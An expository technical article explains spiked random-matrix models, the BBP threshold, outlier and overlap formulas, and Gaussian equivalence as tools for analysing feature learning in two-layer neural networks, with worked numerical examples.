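# Spiked covariance models as solvable models of feature learning in neural networks

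## What a spiked model of feature learning is

A spiked model is a large random matrix with a few strong directions added to it. *Estimation of Low-Rank Matrices via Approximate Message Passing* (2017) describes it as the sum of a low-rank signal matrix and Gaussian noise. A low-rank matrix has only a few independent directions; in a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. Iain Johnstone introduced the version for covariance matrices in 2001, and statisticians use it to work out when a pattern in noisy data is strong enough to find.

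Deep learning theorists also use spiked models to study feature learning. A neural network begins training with random weights. If training adds a low-rank matrix to them, the result is again a random matrix plus a few strong directions. Existing results on spiked models then give the size of those directions and how closely they match the ones that matter for the task.

### The network and its features

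The network in most of this work has two layers. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = (1/√N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x)]

The network has N hidden neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ with d entries, like the input x, and the inner product wᵢ·x is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh or ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). The N values σ(wᵢ·x) are the hidden features of x, and the second layer adds them up with weights aᵢ. The first-layer weight matrix W has the vectors wᵢ as its rows.

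Given n training examples, each an input with a label y, one can leave W at its random starting values and fit only the output weights a. This is the random features model, which is easy to fit because the output is linear in a. One can also train W, which changes the features.

Researchers disagree about how much a network's hidden activations must change before the change counts as feature learning. According to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, everyone agrees that the activations on a given input must at least move from their initial values. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, require more. They assume that the labels depend on the input x through a simpler map, and they define feature learning as estimating that map from data. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026)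 uses the term for "weak recovery". For a single direction, this means that the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction stays above some fixed positive number as the dimension d grows, whereas a random guess achieves only about 1/√d. Weak recovery is the most useful definition here because a spiked model yields exactly that angle.

A network's training loss can fall without the network learning features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weight vectors grow and gather around the three directions of the smaller network. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls but the weights hardly move, which theorists call "lazy" training.

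### Covariance, eigenvalues, ridge regression and kernels

The covariance matrix of the inputs is a d × d matrix whose entry (i, j) is the average product of coordinates i and j after subtracting their means. For example, if d = 2 and the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is 3 times the original vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again. Vectors that the matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors, here 3 and 1, are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the data along the corresponding eigenvector, so the data in this example vary most in the direction (1, 1).

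The example is a spiked covariance matrix because it is the sum of the identity matrix, which has variance 1 in every direction, and a rank-one matrix that adds variance 2 in the diagonal direction. With d = 1,000, the same construction gives 999 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 3.

A weight matrix W is usually not square, so its singular values take the place of eigenvalues. Each singular value is the factor by which W stretches a particular input direction when mapping it to an output direction, and its square is an eigenvalue of WᵀW.

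To fit the output weights, theorists mostly use ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λ times the squared length of a. If F is the n × N matrix of hidden features, the solution is

a = (FᵀF + λn·I)⁻¹ Fᵀy

as in Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*. Along a direction in which F has singular value s, ridge regression keeps the fraction s²/(s² + λn) of the fit that it would make without the penalty. With λn = 1, a direction with s² = 9 keeps 90% and one with s² = 0.1 keeps about 9%. So it matters a good deal whether the useful information lies along the strong directions of F or the weak ones.

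A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, for instance by the inner product of their features. Ridge regression needs only these scores and the labels. For the hidden layer, the n × n matrix of scores is called the conjugate kernel. This kernel doesn't depend on the labels if W stays random, but training W changes it.

### The proportional limit

The calculations take n, d and N to infinity while keeping the ratios n/d and N/d fixed. A problem with n = 4,000 examples, d = 1,000 input dimensions and N = 2,000 neurons then counts as the same problem as one with all three numbers ten times larger.

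If only n grew, the noise would vanish, because with d fixed the sample covariance matrix converges to the true one. In the proportional limit it never does, and even if the true eigenvalues all equal 1, the sample eigenvalues spread over a whole interval, called the bulk. The histogram of the bulk still settles into a fixed curve, which makes calculation possible. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) also argues that a network whose width is close to the number of training examples is more realistic than the enormously wide networks that many lazy-training proofs need.

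### Targets that depend on few directions

The labels usually come from a target function that depends on only a few directions in the input space. A single-index target has the form y = g(β·x), where β is a hidden direction of length 1 and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index target depends on a few such projections. One example is the committee machine, which takes the sign of the input's projection onto each of several hidden directions and outputs the majority sign as the label.

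When the inputs are standard Gaussian, β·x is a standard Gaussian number z, whatever the dimension. One can therefore study g as a function of z alone, and the natural tool is the Hermite expansion. The first Hermite polynomials are

H₀ = 1, H₁ = z, H₂ = z² − 1, H₃ = z³ − 3z

When z is a standard Gaussian, the product of two different Hermite polynomials in z averages to zero, and the square of H_k(z) averages to k!. So the coefficient of H_k in g is the average of g(z)H_k(z), divided by k!.

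For g(z) = z³, the even coefficients are zero by symmetry. The coefficient of H₁ is the average of z⁴, which is 3. The coefficient of H₃ is the average of z⁶ − 3z⁴, divided by 6, which is (15 − 9)/6 = 1. So z³ = 3H₁ + H₃. The average square of z³ is 15, of which the linear part contributes 9, or 60%, and the cubic part contributes 6.

The information exponent is the degree of the first non-constant term with a nonzero coefficient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced it in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and worked out most of the cases below. The last case is from *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026).

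| Function g(z) | Information exponent |
|---|---|
| z, ReLU, z³ | 1 |
| z², \|z\| | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 |
| z² e^(−z²) | 4 |

Subtracting 3z from z³ removes its whole linear part. To see how this affects learning, suppose that g is known and gradient descent has to find β. Ben Arous and colleagues show that the expected loss depends only on the cosine m between the current guess and β. Apart from a constant, the loss is −18m − 12m³ for z³ and −12m³ for z³ − 3z. In 3,000 dimensions, a random start has m of about 0.018. The slope there has a magnitude of about 18 for z³ and 0.012 for z³ − 3z. The second slope is some 1,500 times smaller, and the noise of individual examples easily hides it.

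Gradient descent that uses each example once needs on the order of d examples when the exponent is 1, about d log d when it is 2, and about d^(k−1) when it is k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. In runs at d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. Nearly all of these examples were used to escape the random start. When they started at m = 0.5 instead, training converged quickly for both targets.

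The exponent measures difficulty only for this kind of training. Squaring the labels of z³ − 3z, for example, lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. Bruna and Hsu describe a "generative exponent", the smallest value that any such relabelling can reach. *The Generative Leap* (2025) cites results in which the difficulty for gradient descent that reuses examples depends on this smaller exponent.

### Three places for a spike

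*Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) studies spikes in three different matrices, which are worth distinguishing.

The covariance of the inputs can have a spike before any training. The standard example is data from a few distinct classes, where the differences between class means are directions of large variance. The main questions are whether the hidden layer preserves this structure and whether the structure is related to the labels.

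A spike in the first-layer weights W is different, because it comes from training and can appear even if the inputs are equally spread in all directions. Ba and colleagues prove that the first gradient step is close to a rank-one matrix. For this kind of spike, the question is how far, if at all, training has turned W towards the target direction.

A spike can also appear in the matrix of hidden features, or equivalently in the conjugate kernel. The output layer uses only this matrix, so a spike here directly affects what the whole network can predict. Moniri and colleagues show that, if the gradient step is large enough, one strong direction in the weights produces several spikes in the features, which correspond to the linear part, the quadratic part and so on.

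A spike in one matrix does not guarantee a spike in the next. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, a spike of fixed size in the inputs produces no spike in the kernel if the activation's Hermite expansion has no linear term. If the expansion has a quadratic term, the kernel can have a spike even when the inputs have no structure. A large isolated eigenvalue in a kernel is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned something, because it may come from the activation.

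### The order of the analysis

The calculation goes through the same steps wherever the spike sits.

1. Compute the bulk, meaning the range of eigenvalues or singular values that the random part produces by itself. Without it there is no telling which values are unusual.
2. Find the outlier, a value outside the bulk. A spike produces one only above a certain strength, the BBP transition (after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché).
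3. Measure the overlap between the outlier's eigenvector or singular vector and the target direction. The overlap is the squared cosine of the angle, so it runs from 0 to 1. An outlier with an overlap near 0 is real but useless.
4. Turn the overlap into test error, the average squared error on new inputs after fitting the output layer. A well-aligned direction may still lower the error very little, for instance if the target is mostly nonlinear and the features carry only its linear part.
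5. Compare the result with a trained network.

"Solvable" here means that, in the proportional limit, the edge of the bulk, the position of the outlier, the overlap and the test error converge to deterministic values, with exact formulas in terms of the ratios n/d and N/d, the step size and a few Hermite coefficients. Ba and colleagues concede that some of their formulas are opaque. Simon and colleagues compare solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that one solves completely to learn what to look for in complicated ones.

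The formulas assume infinitely large networks, but simulations show that they hold rather well at ordinary sizes. Ba and colleagues compare their predicted test errors with simulations at d = 512, averaged over 50 runs. Wang and colleagues check their predicted spectra with 5,000 examples and layers 15,000 wide. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) proves that a network after one large gradient step behaves like a random features model with a spike in its weights. It also reports accurate predictions at fairly moderate sizes.

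But these simulations mostly share the theory's assumptions: Gaussian inputs and layers trained one after the other, often with fresh data for the second. They test the mathematics but provide little evidence about whether networks trained in the ordinary way on images or text behave like this. The evidence for such networks is more mixed. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, consider the spiked covariance model a useful qualitative picture of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a trained network. However, the bulk of the eigenvalue spectrum in real Hessians has a heavier tail than the model predicts, which makes it harder to distinguish outliers from the bulk, as the first two steps require.

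## Calculating when a spike can be seen above noise

The first three steps of the analysis, from the bulk to the overlap, have exact answers when the data contain a single spike. The standard setting is the spiked covariance model, which Johnstone (2001) proposed in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, partly because of a speech dataset of 162 recordings of one phoneme, each a list of 256 numbers. Three eigenvalues of the dataset's covariance matrix were much larger than the rest.

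### The model and its bulk

Each input is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance I + θμμᵀ. The spike direction μ has length 1, and θ is the excess variance along it, on top of the 1 that every direction has. One can generate such an input as

x = g + √θ · g₀ · μ

where g is a standard Gaussian vector and g₀ is a separate standard Gaussian number. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls θ the signal-to-noise ratio, because it is the variance of the signal part divided by the variance of the noise in any one direction.

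In practice, the true covariance is unknown and has to be estimated from n inputs. If X is the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs, the sample covariance is S = XᵀX/n. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the top eigenvector of S as its estimate of μ.

As an extreme example of how noise spreads the sample eigenvalues, Johnstone drew a 10 × 10 matrix of standard Gaussian numbers and got values from 3.07 down to 0.003. In the proportional limit, with γ = d/n, the bulk follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has density

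√((b − t)(t − a)) / (2πγt), with a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²

between the edges a and b. If γ is above 1, there are more dimensions than examples, and a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. For d = 500 and n = 2,000, γ is 0.25 and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25. A sample eigenvalue of 2 is therefore no sign of structure in a dataset of this size. Adding a spike leaves the curve as it is, since one spike can pull at most one eigenvalue out of the bulk.

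### The outlier equation

To find where that eigenvalue goes, let M be the sample covariance of pure noise, with the same n and d, and let Σ = I + θμμᵀ. Then S = Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2), which has the same eigenvalues as MΣ = M + θMμμᵀ. This is the noise matrix plus a rank-one matrix. A number λ above the bulk is an eigenvalue of it when

det(M − λI + θMμμᵀ) = 0

Because λ is not an eigenvalue of M, one can divide by det(M − λI). What remains is the determinant of the identity plus a rank-one matrix, which is 1 plus a single number. The condition becomes

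θ · μᵀM(λI − M)⁻¹μ = 1

The matrix (λI − M)⁻¹ is the resolvent of the noise. We have now reduced a problem about a d × d matrix to one equation in one unknown.

The next step uses the randomness. The eigenvectors of M point in random directions that have nothing to do with μ, so each has an overlap of about 1/d with it. The expression μᵀM(λI − M)⁻¹μ therefore converges to the plain average of t/(λ − t) over the Marchenko–Pastur law. Call this average T(λ). It satisfies

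λT = (1 + T)(1 + γT)

and the condition for an outlier is T(λ) = 1/θ. Substituting 1/θ for T gives the position:

λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

The threshold comes from the range of T. As λ moves up from the edge of the bulk, T falls steadily from 1/√γ towards 0. The equation T(λ) = 1/θ has a solution above the bulk only if 1/θ < 1/√γ, which means

θ > √γ

This is the BBP transition. For a weaker spike, the largest eigenvalue of S converges to (1 + √γ)², as it would with no spike. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved the transition for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein (2004) extended the threshold and the outlier position to real and non-Gaussian data in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. They also covered directions with unusually little variance, which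 can produce an outlier below the bulk if γ < 1.

The overlap comes from the same resolvent argument, now for S. The function μᵀ(zI − S)⁻¹μ is a sum over the eigenvectors of S, and each term is that eigenvector's overlap with μ divided by z minus its eigenvalue. Near the outlier one term blows up, and its coefficient is the overlap we want. The algebra above turns the whole function into

(1 + T(z)) / (z · (1 − θT(z)))

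which blows up exactly where T = 1/θ. Its coefficient there is

overlap = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

The overlap is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 for very strong spikes. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* credits an equivalent formula to Johnstone and Lu and notes that, for a spike of fixed strength, PCA recovers the direction exactly only if γ = 0. Some error always remains when d and n are in a fixed ratio.

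### A worked case

Take d = 500 and n = 2,000 again, so that √γ = 0.5.

| Excess variance θ | Largest eigenvalue of S | Overlap with μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.25 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.90 |

An overlap of 0.6 means an angle of about 39 degrees, a considerably larger error than one might expect from the clear gap between 2.25 and 2.5. The outlier is also larger than the true variance along μ. At θ = 1 that variance is 2, but S has an eigenvalue of 2.5. Solving the outlier formula for θ corrects for this and gives the quadratic θ² − (λ − 1 − γ)θ + γ = 0. For λ = 2.5 its roots are 1 and 0.25. The second is below the threshold, so θ = 1.

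The formulas are accurate at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions with two spikes, θ = 2 and θ = 3. The theory predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. One Gaussian sample gave 3.78 and 4.59, and a sample with random signs in place of the Gaussian numbers gave 3.76 and 4.67. At a tenth of the size, the Gaussian values were 3.55 and 4.66.

Close to the threshold, though, finite size matters. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise fluctuates around the edge, and Johnstone showed that its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom law, a skewed distribution from random matrix theory. For real Gaussian data one centres and scales the eigenvalue with

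centre = (√(n−1) + √d)² / n

scale = (√(n−1) + √d) · (1/√(n−1) + 1/√d)^(1/3) / n

In the worked case, the centre is 2.249 and the scale is 0.0136. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the Tracy–Widom law are 0.98 and 2.02, so the largest eigenvalue of pure noise exceeds 2.263 in 5% of samples and 2.277 in 1%. The spike with θ = 0.6 is above the BBP threshold, but it should produce an eigenvalue of 2.267, which is hard to tell from noise with 2,000 examples. With θ = 1, the outlier is about 18 scale units above the centre and easy to detect.

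Baik and colleagues show that, for complex Gaussian data, a well-separated outlier has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation (1 + θ)√(1 − γ/θ²)/√n, which is about 0.04 for θ = 1. Its fluctuations shrink as n^(−1/2), whereas those at the edge shrink as n^(−2/3).

Johnstone applied the Tracy–Widom test to the speech data. The fourth eigenvalue did not look remarkable in a plot, but it was 3,447, above the 99th percentile of 1,768 for noise. The test rejected the noise hypothesis for every eigenvalue down to the twelfth. These rejections rule out equal variances in the remaining directions, but they don't establish twelve distinct spikes, because noise with unequal variances also has a wider bulk.

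### A spike added to a weight matrix

In the data model, the spike stretches the noise. Training instead adds a matrix to the weights, and what matters is both the input direction the neurons have turned toward and how much each neuron takes part. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, describe training this way, with gradient updates to an initially random matrix strengthening a signal and reshaping the bulk until isolated eigenvalues separate from it.

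The relevant formulas are from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. Let

W = W₀ + s · uvᵀ

where W₀ is an N × d random matrix, s is the strength of the spike, u is a unit vector with one entry per neuron, and v is a unit vector in the input space. Suppose that N ≥ d, write c = d/N, and let the entries of W₀ be independent Gaussians with variance 1/N. The singular values of W₀ then fill the interval from 1 − √c to 1 + √c. An outlier appears if s > c^(1/4), and in that case

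singular value = √((1 + s²)(c + s²)) / s

overlap with v = 1 − c(1 + s²) / (s²(s² + c))

overlap with u = 1 − (c + s²) / (s²(s² + 1))

With θ = s² and γ = c, the square of the singular value equals the outlier of the covariance model, and the overlap with v is the same in both models. The fourth root appears only because s is a singular value and θ is its square. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, also conclude that the two models have identical bulks and outliers when the noise entries are independent and identically distributed.

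The overlap with u is new. For N = 2,000, d = 500 and s = 1, the bulk ends at 1.5 and the outlier is at 1.58. The overlap is 0.6 on the input side but only 0.375 on the neuron side, where noise affects 2,000 coordinates. If there are fewer neurons than input dimensions, the two overlap formulas swap and c becomes N/d.

One has to check the scale of the initial weights before using these results. Many networks start with entries of variance 1/d, so that each neuron's weight vector has length about 1. All singular values and thresholds are then larger by a factor of √(N/d), which is 2 in the example, so the bulk ends at 3 and the spike needs a strength of about 1.41.

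Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also cover noise whose bulk has another shape. Let σ₁, …, σ_d be the singular values of W₀. For large matrices, the outlier z solves

A(z) · B(z) = 1/s²

where A(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the d singular values, and B(z) is the same average after adding N − d zeros to the list. The proof resembles the one above. It reduces the question to whether a 2 × 2 matrix is singular, shows that the entries of this matrix converge to A, B and known constants, and solves the limiting equation. Since A and B require only a list of singular values, one can compute them numerically for any noise matrix.

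The threshold depends on the shape of the bulk near its upper edge. It is positive if the density of singular values falls gradually to zero there, as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. A square random orthogonal matrix, a common choice of initial weights, has all its singular values equal to 1, so there is no threshold. Adding a spike with s = 0.5 to this matrix gives an outlier at 1.28, with an overlap of about 0.62 for both the left and right singular vectors. In a square Gaussian matrix, where the threshold is 1, the same spike would be undetectable in the top singular vectors.

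### Different conventions for spike strength

Papers define spike strength and the dimension ratio differently, so it is easy to put a number from one paper into another's formula by mistake. The thresholds below all describe the same transition in the worked case, where the smaller dimension is 500 and the larger is 2,000.

| Source | Strength | Ratio | Threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Guide for Sparse PCA* | excess variance ω | c = 0.25 | √c | 0.5 |
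| Baik and Silverstein | total variance α | c = 0.25 | 1 + √c | 1.5 |
| Baik and colleagues | total variance ℓ | γ² = 4 | 1 + 1/γ | 1.5 |
| Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi | singular value θ | c = 0.25 | c^(1/4) | 0.71 |
| Forner and colleagues | squared singular value ϑ² | A = 4 | 1/√A | 0.5 |

The usual mistake is to confuse excess variance with total variance. If a spike's "strength 1.2" is its total variance, its excess variance is only 0.2 and it can't be seen above the noise here. A spike with an excess variance of 1.2 is well above the threshold.

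### What the formulas assume

The derivation replaced an expression involving μ with an average over all directions, which is valid if the spike is independent of the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi ensure this independence in their model by drawing the spike's directions at random. Spikes that come from training can violate the assumption, because a gradient depends on the weights at which it is computed.

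The entries of the noise must also have light tails. Johnstone cites a theorem that the largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to the edge of the bulk only if the entries have mean zero and a finite fourth moment. Without a finite fourth moment, a few huge entries can create outliers by themselves.

The mean of the noise matters because adding a constant to every entry adds a rank-one matrix, and the top eigenvector can align with it instead of the spike. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025) analyses noise with a nonzero mean and finds that the BBP transition can split in two, with the spike's eigenvalue leaving the bulk at one spike strength and the leading eigenvector beginning to overlap with the spike at another.

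Finally, the number of spikes has to be small compared with the matrix's dimensions. The classical proofs hold this number fixed, so for some time it was unclear how small it had to be. Shmalo (2026), in *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws*, proves that the bulk and outlier formulas still hold when the number of spikes grows, provided it grows more slowly than the dimensions. For Gaussian noise, any such rate is enough. However, spikes of nearly equal strength become impossible to tell apart. One can still say how well the top singular vectors together capture the space that the spikes span, but not which vector belongs to which spike.

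### When the spikes are a fixed fraction of the matrix

If the number of spikes r is a fixed fraction of the smaller dimension q, however small that fraction, the spikes alter the bulk itself, and the Marchenko–Pastur law no longer describes it. Forner and colleagues study this case for r spikes of equal strength ϑ² (in the units of θ). Above a critical strength, the spectrum splits into two continuous pieces, a noise bulk and a signal bulk that contains a fraction r/q of the eigenvalues. A fourth-degree polynomial equation gives the exact shape of both.

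Splitting takes a stronger signal than a single spike would need. With noise of variance 1 and A the larger dimension divided by the smaller, the critical strength for small r/q is

ϑ² ≈ 1/√A + (3/2) · (1 + √A)^(2/3) / A^(5/6) · (r/q)^(1/3)

For A = 4, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.98 · (r/q)^(1/3). It rises from 0.5 to about 0.60 if spikes make up 0.1% of the dimensions, and to about 0.71 if they make up 1%. Because of the cube root, the first few spikes raise the threshold more than later ones do.

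A rough argument explains the exponent. By the one-spike formula, a spike at a small distance δ above the threshold √γ produces an outlier eigenvalue at a distance proportional to δ² from the bulk. With r equal spikes, the outlier eigenvalues repel each other and spread into a band whose width, near the threshold, is proportional to √(δr/n). The band separates from the bulk only when δ² is larger than this width, which requires δ to be at least of order (r/n)^(1/3).

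Forner and colleagues derive their equations with the replica method, a technique from physics that relies on an unproved mathematical continuation. There is still good reason to trust the result, because their general equation agrees with one that mathematicians had found by other means and closely matches simulations, for instance with 2,000 × 1,000 matrices in which a fifth of the directions carry signal. They also study signals whose strengths follow a power law. The upper part of the spectrum then follows the power law too, so counting isolated outliers is no longer a sensible way to measure the signal.

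### Finding a direction below the threshold

The BBP threshold is a limit on PCA, which uses only the top eigenvector of one matrix and no prior assumptions about μ. Methods that use other information can find a direction that PCA misses.

Knowing that μ is sparse can make it possible to find a spike that PCA misses. Suppose that in the worked case θ is 0.4 and μ points along a single input coordinate. PCA fails because 0.4 is below 0.5. But that coordinate has variance 1.4, while the sample variances of the other 499 are all close to 1, the largest being about 1.1, so the spike can be found from the diagonal of S alone. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* covers methods for the general case, in which μ has several nonzero entries at unknown positions. In that case, there can be a gap between what is possible in principle and what fast algorithms achieve. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked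 Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* argues that this gap disappears if μ is an output of a known generative network.

Combining several noisy matrices can also reveal spikes that are too weak to see in any one of them. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Multi-View Spiked Wigner Models* (Yang, Sen and Lu, 2026) considers symmetric matrices with related spikes, on a scale where a single matrix has its threshold at strength 1. For matrices with strengths λᵢ, and spikes with cosines Bᵢⱼ between them, the joint strength is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries √(λᵢλⱼ)·Bᵢⱼ², and the threshold is again 1. Two matrices of strength 0.8 are each below the threshold, but their joint strength is 0.8(1 + B²), where B is the cosine between their spikes, and this exceeds 1 when B is above 0.5.

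If the noise isn't Gaussian, applying a nonlinear function to every entry of the matrix before computing eigenvalues can make the spike easier to detect. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Fluctuations of the largest eigenvalues of transformed spiked Wigner matrices*, prove that the transformed matrix also has a BBP transition, at a critical value of an effective signal-to-noise ratio that depends on the function.

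For neural networks, the most important extra information is the labels. Let θ be 0, so that the inputs have no preferred direction and PCA cannot find μ, and let the label be y = μ·x. The average of y·x over the training examples is μ plus noise of squared length about γ, so its overlap with μ is 1/(1 + γ), or 0.8 in the worked case, and there is no threshold. This average fails for a target such as (μ·x)² − 1, which has no linear part. The top eigenvector of the average of y·xxᵀ can recover μ for that target, but only above a threshold. Gradient descent also combines inputs with labels, which is why it can put a spike in the weights when the inputs have none.

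## What fixed kernels and random features can learn

Evidence that a network has learned features must include a comparison in which the trained features outperform the untrained ones on the same data, since neither a falling error nor an outlier is enough.

There are two baselines. One is the test error of the untrained features for the given n, d and N. The other is a lower bound on the test error of fixed kernels of the usual kinds, where "fixed" means that the kernel doesn't depend on the labels. Ba and colleagues prove that after a small gradient step, the trained features have a lower test error than the untrained ones, but one that is still above this bound.

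### Kernel matrices become linear

Suppose an n × n kernel matrix has entries f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), where f is a smooth function such as the exponential. If d is fixed and n grows, the eigenvalues depend on the whole shape of f. But *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) showed that they depend on very little about f when n and d grow together.

For isotropic inputs, meaning inputs with variance 1 in every direction, xᵢ·xⱼ/d is close to 1 on the diagonal. Off the diagonal it is a random number of typical size 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000. Over such a short range f is nearly a straight line, so one can use the expansion

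f(t) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)t + f″(0)t²/2

The difficulty is that the matrix has n² entries, and small errors can add up. The average of t² is 1/d, and an n × n matrix with every entry equal to 1/d has an eigenvalue of n/d, which does not vanish. El Karoui proves that this average is the only part of the quadratic term that survives, and that the cubic term is negligible. The kernel matrix is then approximately

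(f(0) + f″(0)/(2d)) · 11ᵀ + f′(0) · XXᵀ/d + v · I, with v = f(1) − f(0) − f′(0)

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. The last term corrects the diagonal, where the straight line is wrong. The largest singular value of the approximation error goes to zero, so all eigenvalues agree in the limit, as do the eigenvectors of outliers.

For f(t) = eᵗ, v is 0.718. With n = 2,000 and d = 1,000, the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d lie between 0.17 and 5.83, and the kernel shifts them all up by v. The kernel also has one eigenvalue near 2,000, which comes from f(0) = 1 and carries no information about the data.

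XXᵀ/d is the kernel of ordinary linear regression, and adding a multiple of the identity has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Regression with a nonlinear kernel is therefore linear ridge regression with a built-in penalty, although people choose such kernels to fit nonlinear functions. El Karoui cautions that the result relies on the inputs being nearly equal in length and almost orthogonal, which may not hold for real data.

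### Gaussian equivalence

The hidden features of an untrained network simplify in a similar way. Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, computed the bulk of the eigenvalue spectrum for Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs and an activation with mean zero. Their formula depends on the activation σ through only two numbers, the average of σ(G)² and the square of the average slope σ′(G), where G is a standard Gaussian variable. The average slope is the coefficient of the linear term in the Hermite expansion of σ. In their simulations with randomly chosen activations, the training error depended only on the ratio of these two numbers.

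Gaussian equivalence extends this from the spectrum to the errors. It states that one can replace the features σ(Wx) by

μ₀1 + μ₁Wx + μ₂z

without changing the training or test error in the proportional limit. Here z is a vector of N independent standard Gaussian numbers, and

μ₀ = average of σ(G)

μ₁ = average of G·σ(G)

μ₂² = average of σ(G)² − μ₀² − μ₁²

Many papers assume μ₀ = 0 and store the neurons as columns of W, so they write μ₁Wᵀx + μ₂z. Here μ₂ measures everything beyond the linear part and is not the coefficient of H₂.

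Once W is fixed, nothing about σ(Wx) is random for a given x, so the noise term needs an explanation. Write the output of neuron i as μ₀ + μ₁wᵢ·x + rᵢ(x), where rᵢ collects the Hermite terms of degree 2 and above. This remainder has variance μ₂² and is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. For two neurons with unit-length weights at cosine ρ, the remainders have covariance

2c₂²ρ² + 6c₃²ρ³ + …

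where c₂, c₃ and so on are the Hermite coefficients of σ. Random weight vectors are almost perpendicular, with ρ of order 1/√d, so the covariance is at most of order 1/d. The remainders therefore have nearly the same means and covariances as independent noise.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, prove that this is enough. They replace the true features with the Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and bound the effect of each replacement on the fit. The remainder is still a deterministic function of x, but a regression on only about d examples can't make use of it. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and weights and an odd activation, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), and covers other smooth convex losses besides squared loss. ReLU isn't odd, but in their simulations with d = 200 and n = 600 the errors of the two models were already very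 close.

The kernel and feature calculations agree. For an infinitely wide layer and inputs of length √d, the kernel has f(0) = μ₀², f′(0) = μ₁² and f(1) = E[σ(G)²], so v = μ₂². The same nonlinear part of the activation appears as noise in the features and as a ridge penalty in the kernel.

### The floor for fixed kernels

Suppose that the target function is a constant plus a linear part b*·x plus a nonlinear part of variance V. By Gaussian equivalence, the prediction of a random features model is a constant plus b·x plus noise, where b = μ₁Wᵀa/√N. If the constants match, the test error is

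|b* − b|² + μ₂²|a|²/N + V

There are no cross terms, because the nonlinear part of the target is uncorrelated with both the linear functions of x and the noise. The output weights a affect only the first two terms, so the error is at least V. Changing the ridge penalty or raising n/d or N/d to a larger fixed value can't bring the error below V. Ba and colleagues state the bound for random features and for smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs or the distance between them. Such kernels are rotation-invariant, since rotating all inputs together leaves them unchanged.

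The centred ReLU target y = max(0, β·x) − 0.399 has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. Its linear part has coefficient 1/2 and so contributes 0.25. Fixed kernels and random features cannot learn the remaining 0.091, about 27% of the variance. For other single-index targets, with z = β·x, the unlearnable share is 36% for the sign function, 40% for z³ and 100% for |z| or z², which have no linear part.

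One can also calculate how quickly untrained features approach the floor. For an infinitely wide ReLU layer with no explicit ridge penalty, the problem reduces to linear ridge regression in which the nonlinear part of the target acts as label noise. The standard formula for ridge regression then gives a test error of 0.091 · (1 + u), where u is the positive solution of

κu² + (n/d − 1 + κ)u = 1, with κ = μ₂²/μ₁² = 0.363

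| n/d | Test error | Share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.117 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.101 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.092 | 27% |

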